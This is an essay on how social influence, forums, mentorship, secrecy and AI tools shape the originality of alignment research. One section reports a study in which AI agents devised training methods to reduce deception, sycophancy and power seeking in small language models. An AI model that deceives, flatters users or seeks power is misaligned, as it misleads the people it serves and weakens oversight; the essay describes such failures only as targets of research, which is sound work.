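One weakness of the experiment was that students who saw only the average guess got poor information, because a few enormous guesses distorted it. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the students' first guesses averaged 2,644. Their geometric mean, which extreme values affect much less, was 132. Students who saw every answer also converged, however. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) treats the experiment's result as surprising and cites earlier experiments in which feedback from a group did improve accuracy.

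A research field needs somebody to have a good idea and other people to notice it, so its progress doesn't depend on the average of its members' ideas. Narrowing the range of ideas that people consider is therefore harmful mainly when it excludes the good one.

### Promoting papers online

If online attention changes what researchers build on, promoting a paper should increase its citations. Most randomised trials have found little or no effect.

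*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté et al., 2024) reports an experiment by eleven scientists with about 15,000 Twitter followers each. Each scientist chose one journal in their field and, ten times, picked five new papers from it at random, tweeted about one and did not tweet about the other four. In the five journals with download data, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet. After three years, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. The average tweet brought 18 clicks to the paper, so a large effect on citations would have been surprising.

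*A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* covered 177 articles and found that promotion had no significant effect on citations after two years, though the promoted articles had slightly fewer. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* covered 162 articles and found that promotion raised a score for online attention but not citations.

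Branch and colleagues describe problems with several earlier trials that reported citation gains. In a trial of 694 cardiology articles, promoted articles got 12% more citations, but they were also free to read for a day, and the difference is not significant once the analysis accounts for the uneven spread of citations. In a surgery trial, promoted papers gained 3.1 citations in a year, compared with 0.7 for the others. Davis (2020) questioned that result in *Intention to Tweet*, and an outside reanalysis found no benefit, though the researchers who ran the trial stand by it. A campaign for 24 papers in a headache journal used press releases, videos and Reddit as well as tweets. Citations rose by 17% and 19% in two databases, and by a non-significant 11% in a third.

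The Scholarly Kitchen's *fill in the blank leads to more citations* (2022) suggests that these trials are probably so common because they are cheap to run. When many people run small trials, a few will find an effect by chance, and a headline about how to get cited will spread more easily than one reporting no effect. An occasional post by a scientist probably does very little for a paper's citations, though a large campaign may help a bit.

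Machine learning might be different, because the field moves fast and its researchers use social media heavily. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who post new papers to large audiences on X. They matched each shared paper with one that neither had shared, on a similar topic, by similarly prominent authors, and from the same year and conference or journal. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

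This was not a randomised trial, and the two influencers may be good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. Weissburg and colleagues compared conference reviewers' scores for 939 pairs of papers and found no significant difference. When they used those scores to adjust for hidden differences in quality, the estimated effect shrank but did not disappear. But reviewers might miss something an influencer notices, such as an accompanying tool that many people will want to use. The influencers probably have some effect, but less than the raw medians suggest.

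The study also found that AK had shared 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared, so following both gives a reader less variety than she might think. Weissburg and colleagues warn that relying on a few such people could skew which topics researchers pay attention to.

These studies counted citations, downloads and attention scores, but none measured whether online attention made researchers' next projects more or less original. People can cite a paper in a list of related work without changing what they do. To test the effect on originality, someone could promote randomly chosen topics to randomly chosen researchers and compare what those researchers work on over the following year. Such a trial might work better in alignment than in ecology, because alignment is a small enough field for one popular post to reach most people who work on a topic. But for the same reason, researchers who didn't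 see the post would soon hear about it from those who did.

### Votes on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

On LessWrong, a post's karma is the total of its votes, and votes from high-karma users count for more. The site's traditional front page ranks posts by karma but pushes them down as they get older. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate score based on its members' votes.

Early luck can affect how many people read a post. Suppose, as a simplification, that a site ranks posts by karma divided by age in hours. Mara and Tom publish equally good posts at noon. An established user whose vote counts for more than most happens to open Mara's first and upvotes it, and by two o'clock her post has 10 karma and Tom's has 4. Mara's scores 5 and Tom's scores 2, so hers appears higher, and more people read it and vote for it. Both posts eventually drop off the front page as they age, but by then many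 more people have read Mara's.

Votes may also favour some kinds of work over others. One LessWrong commenter said that researchers can contribute to a field without settled methods either by finding flaws in somebody else's framework or by developing a useful new one. He thought the forum mostly produced and rewarded critiques, and that after reading about twenty of them one could guess how the next would go. He therefore published mainly as preprints and copied some of his work to the forum.

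The complaint is plausible, though it is only one person's impression. Readers who already know a famous framework can follow a criticism of it in ten minutes, while a new framework might take them an afternoon. Anyone who wants votes therefore has a reason to write about ideas that are already popular, even if only to attack them. Someone could test this fairly easily by labelling a few hundred posts as criticism or new proposals and comparing their karma, controlling for quality and the author's reputation. The complaint also fits poorly with the fear that everyone on the forums agrees, because it implies that people do disagree, but about the same few things.

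A big advantage of forums for unusual work is early feedback. If Mara posts a half-finished idea on Monday, somebody may point out a fatal flaw on Tuesday. A journal would normally require a finished paper and take months to reply, and might have no reviewer who understands the topic. An idea that fits no existing discipline may get its only serious readers on a forum. Most of the useful feedback is in the comments, which give reasons. Votes are verdicts without reasons, and such verdicts sometimes misled Assaad's simulated researchers, so Mara would lose little by ignoring her post's karma.

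Other LessWrong users have suggested changing how the site counts votes, so that a post gets more weight if people who usually disagree with each other both like it. X already uses a method like this for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts. It predicts each rating from four things:

rating = general mood + reader's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (reader's polarity × note's polarity)

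Polarity is a position on whatever dispute most divides the readers, and the program infers it from the ratings. The helpfulness term is the appeal a note still has after the program accounts for the note's side in that dispute.

Suppose a forum has 90 readers in one camp, with polarity +1, and 10 in another, with polarity −1. For simplicity, ignore general mood and friendliness. Everyone in the large camp rates one post 1, and everyone in the small camp rates it 0. Its average rating is 0.9, but its helpfulness is only 0.5, because the large camp's rating is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the small camp's is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Everyone rates a second post 0.8, so its average and helpfulness are both 0.8. The proposed method would therefore rank the second post above the first, reversing the order given by ordinary votes.

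This would make it harder for a large camp to fill the front page with posts that only its own members like, but it is less clear that it would help original work. A new idea may at first appeal to only a few people in one camp and baffle everyone else, and this method would rank it low. Posts that every camp likes may also tend to be summaries and tutorials. Showing each reader a few random low-karma posts might do more to help unusual ideas.

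### AI and the range of scientific topics

AI can narrow a field if researchers choose questions that AI methods can answer, or if they get their questions from the same AI model. The largest study of AI in science is mostly about the first of these.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that had used AI, based on titles and abstracts. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't.

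Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a vector and calculating how wide a region a batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered a region 4.63% narrower than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. The abundance of data on a topic seemed to explain much of where scientists used AI, while the topic's funding and earlier impact explained almost nothing. AI papers also led to 22% less engagement among later researchers, meaning that papers citing the same AI paper were less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues call these groups of later researchers "lonely crowds" and found signs that their members sometimes repeat one another's work without knowing it.

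People in a lonely crowd were all attracted by the same popular paper but are insulated from one another's results. This is close to the worst combination for a field, since they work on similar things and can't learn from each other's attempts.

The 4.63% difference is small, and some of it may come from vocabulary, because papers that use neural networks all have to mention them. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences. They left out computer science, and most of the AI in their data was older software for finding patterns rather than chatbots that suggest projects. If a scientist asked a chatbot for an idea and didn't mention it in the title or abstract, the study would have missed it.

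Other work suggests that AI can also broaden research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins. Scientists moved toward less-studied proteins because AlphaFold supplied data that had been missing, which fits Hao and colleagues' explanation well. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, depending on how they use it.

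A field can become narrower while its papers become more novel. If ten scientists in ten specialties are each the first in their specialty to use the same kind of neural network, each paper combines ideas in a new way, but the ten papers have more in common than earlier papers from those specialties did. So a researcher can't tell from her own work whether a tool is making her field more uniform.

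### How similar are ideas from AI models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give similar answers to open-ended questions, whether one model answers repeatedly or different models answer. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that much of this similarity arises because the answers address the same question. Two texts about time will share many words even if they make different points. For roughly half of the questions, answers that expressed different ideas still had an average similarity above 0.7, the original study's threshold.

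Some real repetition remained, and it varied greatly by topic. About 72% of answers about "change" expressed the same idea, while the most common idea about "nature" accounted for 23%. If twenty people each took one answer, about fourteen would share an idea on "change" and about five on "nature". Changing the instructions made the answers more varied.

Research ideas show a similar pattern. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 models proposed hypotheses in response to papers on materials science and biology. Different models tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. Answer length did not explain the similarity, and answers about different papers were less alike, so the measure was not simply rating all texts as similar. Human scientists who all read the same paper might also converge, but the experiment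 did not include that comparison. It therefore shows that switching models adds little variety, but not that models are less varied than people.

*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) reports a pilot study in which AI generated one research direction for each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI. Some ideas were repeated even in this small group. The directions also suited their intended researchers better than they suited the others. Asking for variety alone therefore has limited value, since an unusual project is no use to someone who lacks the skills to carry it out.

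An idea can also look more novel than it is. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the experts' ideas ended up ahead on many measures. Models have improved a lot since then, so the ranking may no longer hold. Judging novelty from a proposal is a more lasting problem, because a vague proposal can sound new until somebody has to decide exactly what to do.

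### Automated alignment researchers

The most direct evidence on AI-generated alignment ideas comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten known problems in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes, get a score and post the result on a forum the other agents could read.

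The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method had closed. A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not win by doing well on a single test. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

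For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison of people and AI.

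Comparing the human and AI ideas gives little evidence of who was more original. On sycophancy, 98% of the AI agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known paper from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used one family of standard techniques. On two problems, the agents switched to a different family once it scored better. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The human and the agents had not seen each other's proposals, but they could draw on the same published research.

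Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would make the agents' search more varied. On one problem, some teams of five agents started from five different human ideas and others from a single shared one. At first, the five-idea teams' attempts were about as varied as an even spread over 3.7 types of method, compared with 2.8 for the single-idea teams. The agents could see one another's scores, and the difference was gone after about 20 attempts. In the second half of the search, all the teams were down to about 1.3 types. Starting from five ideas did not improve the final result either.

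A stricter rule did keep the agents away from familiar methods. In two further runs, an agent could test a method only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The new methods did at least as well as the old ones on the main tests. In simulated conversations, the new method was much safer than the old one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

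These novelty scores call for some caution because the rule selected methods that an AI judge rated surprising, and the models that later scored them came from the same company as the judge and the agents. If those models share a blind spot, a method could look new to all of them but familiar to a human expert, or the reverse. Still, the result suggests that the agents' usual lack of variety is partly a default that a simple instruction can change.

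Chen and colleagues ran a test similar to the experiments on how much contact helps groups. When they removed the shared forum, the five agents could no longer see one another's results, and the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. This would be evidence against insulation from others' results, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than these 6.2 percentage points.

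Originality was not very important for these ten problems. The agents had a reliable score, experiments that were easy to run and many published methods, so they could get far by trying variations of a known idea. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment also includes important tasks that are vague and hard to check, and that automated research on them could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Shared ideas are more dangerous in these tasks because if the researcher, the AI that suggested her project and the AI that reviews it all make the same wrong assumption, no score will reveal the error.

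### Asking the same model as everyone else

Suppose Mara stops reading LessWrong so that its opinions won't influence her, and asks a popular AI model what to work on. The model has probably learned from years of public writing about alignment, including forum posts, so it may well suggest whatever the forums have discussed most. It will also leave out the author's name, the votes and the objections in the comments. Mara would still be getting a summary of the community's views, but she would find it harder to recognize it as one. If thirty other people ask the same question, several of them will probably start similar projects.

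How much this matters depends on what she asks for. If she asks whether anyone has already tried her idea, the model exposes her to other people's results, which is usually good. If she asks which of five projects is the most promising, she may get the same answer as many other people. She could write down her own ideas and reasons first, then use the model to look for earlier work and mistakes. She would probably also get more unusual suggestions by giving it something other people don't have, such as the results of her own failed experiments, than by asking a second company's model the same question.

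## Independent work in alignment: what has been tried and advised

Some people in alignment have tried stronger forms of insulation than ignoring karma or writing down their ideas before consulting an AI model. One programme trained newcomers without teaching them any established researcher's approach, and one organisation stopped publishing most of its work. Both fell short of their aims, though it is hard to tell how much of that was due to insulation.

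### Refine

In 2022 Adam Shimi, who worked at the London AI safety company Conjecture, thought alignment had far too few approaches. None of the existing ones seemed to him a full solution, and he believed that scientists usually solve hard problems by combining evidence from many different attempts. He cared most about conceptual research, the study of what the alignment problem is and what a solution would look like, because most new approaches begin there.

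Shimi blamed the shortage partly on how newcomers learned. Most studied under a researcher who already had an approach, and adopted that researcher's view of the problem before forming their own. People who started alone got almost no feedback. Others thought, wrongly in his view, that they first had to read all the literature or master mathematics and machine learning.

Refine was Shimi's attempt to fix this. It was a paid programme, modelled on start-up incubators, that ran from August to October 2022. Five participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. They spent the next ten weeks proposing ideas. They discussed each idea's assumptions and failings with Shimi, wrote it up, and then either extended it or started another. Shimi, the only mentor, hoped that a generalist could find faults in almost any approach without steering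 people toward a particular one. When he advertised the programme, he retold a story about a juggler who took his best moves from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper punch machine.

A few weeks after Refine ended, Shimi assessed it in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. He had wanted to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas", and he scored the programme 0 out of 5 by that standard. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different. Of the other three, one was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before starting on alignment. Shimi planned no second cohort.

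Shimi thought he had recruited from the wrong places. He had advertised on rationalist and effective altruist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished he had selected more strongly for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and cope with the strain of working independently.

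Shimi also regretted teaching too little. In hindsight, he would have started with a broad tour of existing research and an early effort to find holes in everyone's picture of the problem. This counts against the view that newcomers should keep away from the field's ideas, because Shimi wanted radical newcomers and still concluded that they needed to see more of the field sooner.

All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Other researchers were less complimentary, and some of the participants had already worked in the field.

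Five people are too few to show whether the method works. Even if one participant in ten went on to start a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent result for three months, a cohort of five would produce no such agenda 59% of the time (0.9⁵). There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same five people would have done with a conventional mentor, or with a stipend and no programme. Shimi judged the results within weeks, by his own sense of what counted as radical, although unusual work often takes years to show promise.

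Refine was also a fairly mild form of insulation. Participants had no mentor with an agenda, but they read other people's work, met many alignment researchers and posted on the field's main forum. If they ended up close to established approaches, their remaining contact with the field could explain it as well as the lack of teaching could.

Shimi came to doubt the aim as well, because training other people to find new directions meant leaving the question of what alignment needs to somebody else, and he had his own plan for working on it. He also thought other programmes had filled part of the gap since he first had the idea.

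### Apprentices and outsiders

One of those programmes, MATS, takes nearly the opposite approach, since fellows usually work within their mentor's area. When MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part or a significant one, and 82% said the same of their peers. One alumnus most valued "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which is what Shimi feared.

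Many MATS fellows have chosen similar topics. MATS found that 52% of presentations in its winter 2023–24 programme featured interpretability, and interest in it was also common among surveyed alumni who planned to stay in research. Mentorship could explain this, but interpretability was popular throughout the field at the time, so many fellows may have arrived wanting to work on it. The label also covers many different methods.

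Learning from a mentor doesn't stop people from starting something of their own. MATS alumni founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. A founder of Timaeus thought that something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. According to MATS, 10% of alumni from before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups. A new organisation doesn't always bring a new approach, though. MATS is also selective, with about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and some of those who got in would surely have founded something without it.

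The way MATS chooses them may also keep out people with unusual backgrounds. For its main track in 2026, which covers experimental work, MATS gave each applicant a score made up of 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills. It multiplied the research part by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects on offer. Suppose a biologist and an interpretability researcher each get 80 out of 100 on all three parts. The interpretability researcher's total stays at 80, but the biologist's falls to 64:

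0.5 × (80 × 0.6) + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 64

This rule is sensible for a programme that has to produce research in twelve weeks, but it would be a poor way to find Shimi's linguist.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) offers fellowships to researchers from other disciplines who might bring something new to alignment. Shimi thought it had gathered a more varied group than he had, but that it also had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. There seems to be no survey of its alumni's agendas like the one MATS ran, so it is hard to say whether the fellows kept their original perspectives or adopted those of the people around them. The idea behind the program has some support from other sciences, where work that crosses fields is unusually likely to become influential once published.

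People also disagree about how much variety the field needs. A MATS director wrote in 2023 that the programme did not try to maximise originality, because good original work also requires broad and deep knowledge. The person he was arguing with went further and thought a field with so few people and so little time should develop five to seven conceptual approaches, or even fewer.

### MIRI's private research

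The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried withholding its work from the rest of the field. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that most new results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them.

One reason was safety. MIRI hoped to find new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to understand and align, and it feared that the same insights could help others build more powerful AI. It often takes years to see where an idea leads, so staff could not easily tell which ideas were safe to share.

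Soares also expected secrecy to help people think. Some researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas that they hadn't yet checked for danger. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. Soares added that people don't notice how much effort they spend imagining how their work will look to others until they stop.

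He also claimed that solitary or geographically isolated people have often done the early work in a science, but gave no count of such cases. He suggested that they could perhaps slowly develop a new way of describing something without constantly translating it into everyone else's language. His main example was Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. But Maxwell did this by reading Faraday's work, so the example supports being left alone for a while more than it supports secrecy.

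MIRI said it expected the policy to make recruiting and fundraising harder, reduce feedback from outsiders, and limit how much its work sped up other people's research. It still thought the policy would make its own research considerably faster.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he didn't mention secrecy as a possibility. By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research. The project was trying to replace the foundations of modern machine learning, so it would probably have failed even if it had shared its results. Without a similar project that did share them, nobody can tell how much secrecy helped or hurt.

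MIRI also experienced a second kind of separation by accident, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed its Berkeley office in 2020 and many of its researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside. They reported "surprisingly large benefits" from living somewhere quiet with several colleagues, including quicker feedback and more changes of direction. The biggest change was giving up the private project. The researchers had less contact with the Bay Area but more with one another, so their experience is weak evidence about working alone. The report also comes from an organisation that was already considering a move away from Berkeley.

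*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes a later project, in which Thomas Kwa spent a year from September 2022 on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team in case they helped AI companies, and the team needed his approval to pass on anything he did share. Because the team's own ideas grew partly out of his, they often couldn't tell what they were free to discuss with outsiders, and mostly discussed nothing. Kwa later thought they had been too cautious. When the team finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier.

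Besides secrecy, Kwa blamed the team's limited research experience, its lack of concrete problems to work on, and its limited time with Soares, whom it usually saw in only one week out of six. Kwa also said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought people were mistaken, which made the team less willing to disagree with him. This is one person's account of a project that disappointed him, but it shows how a team can be well protected from the field's opinions and still defer to someone it works with.

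### Withholding one's work and limiting what one reads

MIRI withheld its research but did not try to limit its researchers' exposure to outside ideas. Soares wrote in 2018 that contact with the lively field of machine learning tended to spark ideas. Keeping work private can free a researcher from worrying about an audience, but it does not keep out other people's ideas. Reading less does, though a researcher who still posts everything she writes may worry about her audience as much as ever. MIRI's record is therefore poor evidence about reading less, however one interprets it.

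What one group shares also affects other groups' work. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that MIRI's secrecy kept outsiders from really knowing what it had tried in some areas or how the attempts had gone. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) thought that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. If so, outsiders received MIRI's verdict without the results behind it. In Assaad's simulations, groups that shared only verdicts did worse than groups that shared nothing.

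Delaying publication would avoid some of this harm. Mara could keep an idea to herself for three months, to avoid defending it too early, and then publish it even if it failed. Kwa suggested the reverse order for work that might be dangerous. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so a team could work in public until its results became impressive and then go private.

### Thinking before reading

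People in alignment sometimes advise newcomers to think about the problem for themselves before reading others' work. The argument for this depends on four claims: early exposure narrows the ideas a person considers, the narrowing lasts, the field's present ideas are inadequate, and the person can do better alone.

There is decent evidence that seeing other people's ideas narrows one's own, though none of it comes from alignment. For example, students' estimates converged once they saw one another's. But in the experiment on uses for a brick, good suggestions helped people think of rarer ideas, so the effect depends a lot on what people see. A newcomer who reads nothing about alignment has probably still picked up ideas about it from films, news stories and conversations with AI models, and those may be more alike than the ideas of researchers.

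It is less clear that the narrowing lasts. Research on changing fields suggests that changing direction is hard once a researcher has built skills and a reputation around one approach, but people do it. Kwa spent a year on a project whose purpose, as he described it, was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, and by the end he wanted to work on interpretability and on controlling AI systems. Someone who has spent a year alone building her own framework may be as reluctant to leave it as an apprentice is to leave a mentor's.

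If the field's present ideas were good, newcomers would lose little by starting from them. Many researchers agree that no current method would reliably align a system much more capable than people, but a method that fails as a complete solution can still be a useful part of one. Shimi, who wanted radically new agendas, expected many existing approaches to be "productive mistakes" that later work could build on.

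### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, has made the harshest case that the field is stuck. He compares most of its researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He says they work on easy problems instead of the ones that must be solved for humanity to survive.

The first of Wentworth's two explanations is selection. He imagines two graduates on short grants. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another kind of work. Bob takes on an easier problem, gets some small results and has his grant renewed. After many rounds, the field consists mostly of people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

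His other explanation is that people flinch. In his example, Carol is studying how to get an AI system to report what it really knows. She realises that if someone tampers with the system's sensors, a failure could become impossible to detect. She wonders how to solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds returns to an easier version. Her friends treat the easier work as useful, so nothing prompts her to go back.

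Both stories are plausible but only illustrative. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and links to other posts for the arguments. One later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible, because people should prioritise problems they can make progress on, and said Wentworth had been wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another found his account of selection and flinching insightful, but thought that people can also do great work by following their curiosity without aiming directly at the whole problem.

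If selection is the main cause, reading less won't help much. Alice could ignore every forum post and still lose her grant, so she needs protection from her funder's preferences. If flinching is the main cause, Carol might gain from hearing less praise for easy work, but she might gain more from colleagues who can see a way into the hard problem. Along these lines, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a PhD to form a community mostly separate from the current field.

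Wentworth's model for a separate community is ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. One of its organisers, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had been one of the five participants in Refine. He shared some of Wentworth's worries but thought it was silly to dismiss most of the field, and he defended several of its popular lines of research. So even this separate community would probably expose its members to the field's ideas, and they might be better off for that.

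One commenter argued that if other people can't tell for years whether work is good, funders have no way to choose whom to support. Someone who has produced nothing visible for three years may be close to an important idea, but is more likely to be stuck. Funders would face this problem even if they all accepted Wentworth's view. Another commenter preferred to see people take such gambles if they could fund themselves or find a way to show progress as they went.

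### Doing better alone

Supporters of solitary work often cite Albert Einstein, who took about ten years to get from his first inkling of special relativity to the theory and nearly gave up several times. A researcher who needs visible results every few months could not work like that. But Einstein also kept in touch with other people. He sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime and received more than 16,200, and Charles Darwin sent at least 7,591, as a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out. Many of these letters may have had nothing to do with science, but when Einstein needed a suitable geometry for general relativity, he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, who helped him find it.

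Famous loners are also a biased sample. For every Einstein there may be many people who were just as obsessed but discovered nothing important, and historians rarely write about them. One newcomer to alignment wrote that talk of solving the problem from first principles had led him to do either nothing or work that was only loosely related. He found that alignment researchers actually relied heavily on earlier research, improved on it and ran experiments, which he thought was quite a good approach.

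The reply that progress builds on earlier work has better evidence than most of the original argument. Scientists who lost access to foreign results during the First World War introduced fewer new ideas. But they lost that access for years, while a newcomer who thinks for a weekend before reading any papers loses almost nothing.

How long she waits is therefore the main question. If each of the four claims independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 24%. That could easily justify two days of thinking before reading, because two days is a short time and she would learn something from the attempt anyway, but it is a weak reason to avoid the literature for a year.

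### Practices for individual researchers

The simplest practice is to write down one's own view before reading other people's. Suppose Mara wants to know whether training a model to admit its mistakes would make it more honest in general. She could spend an hour writing her answer, her reasons, how confident she is and what would change her mind. If her view changes after she reads, she can check whether an argument persuaded her or she changed it because someone she admires disagreed.

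Nobody seems to have tested this on alignment researchers. The students in the estimation experiment all gave their own answer before they saw anyone else's, and they still converged. So writing a view down probably doesn't protect it, but it does give Mara a copy to return to. In favour of writing first, one LessWrong user said that when he researched a topic before stating his opinion, he often lost interest or overwrote the subtler parts of his original idea without noticing. He also admitted that he rarely managed to write first.

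Mara could also look at what an experiment did and found, and decide what it shows, before she opens the comments. The evidence from the wartime loss of foreign results and the simulations of shared verdicts supports this indirectly. She shouldn't skip the comments, since somebody may have found an error she missed.

If Mara gives up on an approach, she could publish a page on what she tried and why she stopped. Simulated communities did best when members reported every approach, including those they thought worthless. The complaints about MIRI also suggest that other researchers want to know about failures. Publishing them helps the field more than it helps Mara, unless someone replies who knows how to fix the problem.

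Working with one or two other people might make a long separation from the community easier to bear. The only evidence is testimony, though it comes from several sources. MIRI's staff liked their shared houses, and one alumnus told MATS that independent research was "incredibly grueling and lonesome". A partner can also find a researcher's mistakes, but may start to share her blind spots after a few months.

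Planned periods of contact have the best evidence of these practices. Experiments have tested something similar on people, but only over minutes or hours and with mixed results, so Mara would have to guess at the timing. She could work on her own idea for a month while still reading new results, then show it to someone who doesn't share her assumptions and ask what would make them abandon it. If that person quickly finds a mistake from her first week, she should show her work sooner next time.

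## How funders and organisations can protect unusual research

Mara can write down her views before reading, and publish her failures, without anyone's permission. But she needs funding to spend three years on an idea that will probably fail, and if the idea works, most of the benefit will go to other people. How much unusual research a field gets therefore depends largely on its funders and employers.

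### Why researchers leave exploration to others

In the earlier example, a researcher with nine years left could expect to lose 0.2 of a result by testing an untried method and to gain 0.225 from what the test revealed. If Mara runs the test herself, she comes out 0.025 ahead. If Tom runs it and tells her the outcome, she gains the full 0.225, which is nine times as much. Tom has the same incentive to let Mara run the test, so they may both wait.

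Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, found this free-rider problem in simulations of scientists who keep testing options that look worse. Each scientist would rather leave the risky tests to colleagues, so the group explores less than it should. They concluded that in some situations science would do better if somebody actively encouraged unpopular, risky work than if institutions left scientists alone. According to *Bandit Social Learning With Exploration Episodes*, a more recent theoretical paper, outside encouragement is necessary even when people already explore a little on their own.

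One remedy is to share the credit. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) shows that, in an economic model, people put in the right amount of effort if they divide the credit according to how hard each was working when the breakthrough came. A researcher who was testing a different idea at the time would then get some of the credit. This would be hard to arrange in alignment, where people may disagree for years about whether a breakthrough has happened.

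Competition for credit can also encourage exploration, even if funders and organisations do nothing. If fifteen of twenty researchers work on one method, Mara has a better chance of being first with another. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have both modelled this effect, and Wu and O'Connor accept that it may spread researchers across methods, though not necessarily by the right amount. It also depends on other people caring who was first, so Mara gets no credit for an early result on a question her colleagues think is pointless.

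### What Wu and O'Connor recommend

Wu and O'Connor looked for ways to produce transient diversity, the temporary variety of approaches that Zollman got from sparse networks. They rejected his method, which was to reduce communication. Holding fewer conferences or publishing journals more slowly would delay work on easy problems as well as hard ones, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which are which. Reducing communication could also split a field into lasting camps, and it goes against the norm that academics share what they find. They made an exception for short separations that help people check results, as when several laboratories test the same hypothesis independently and then compare findings.

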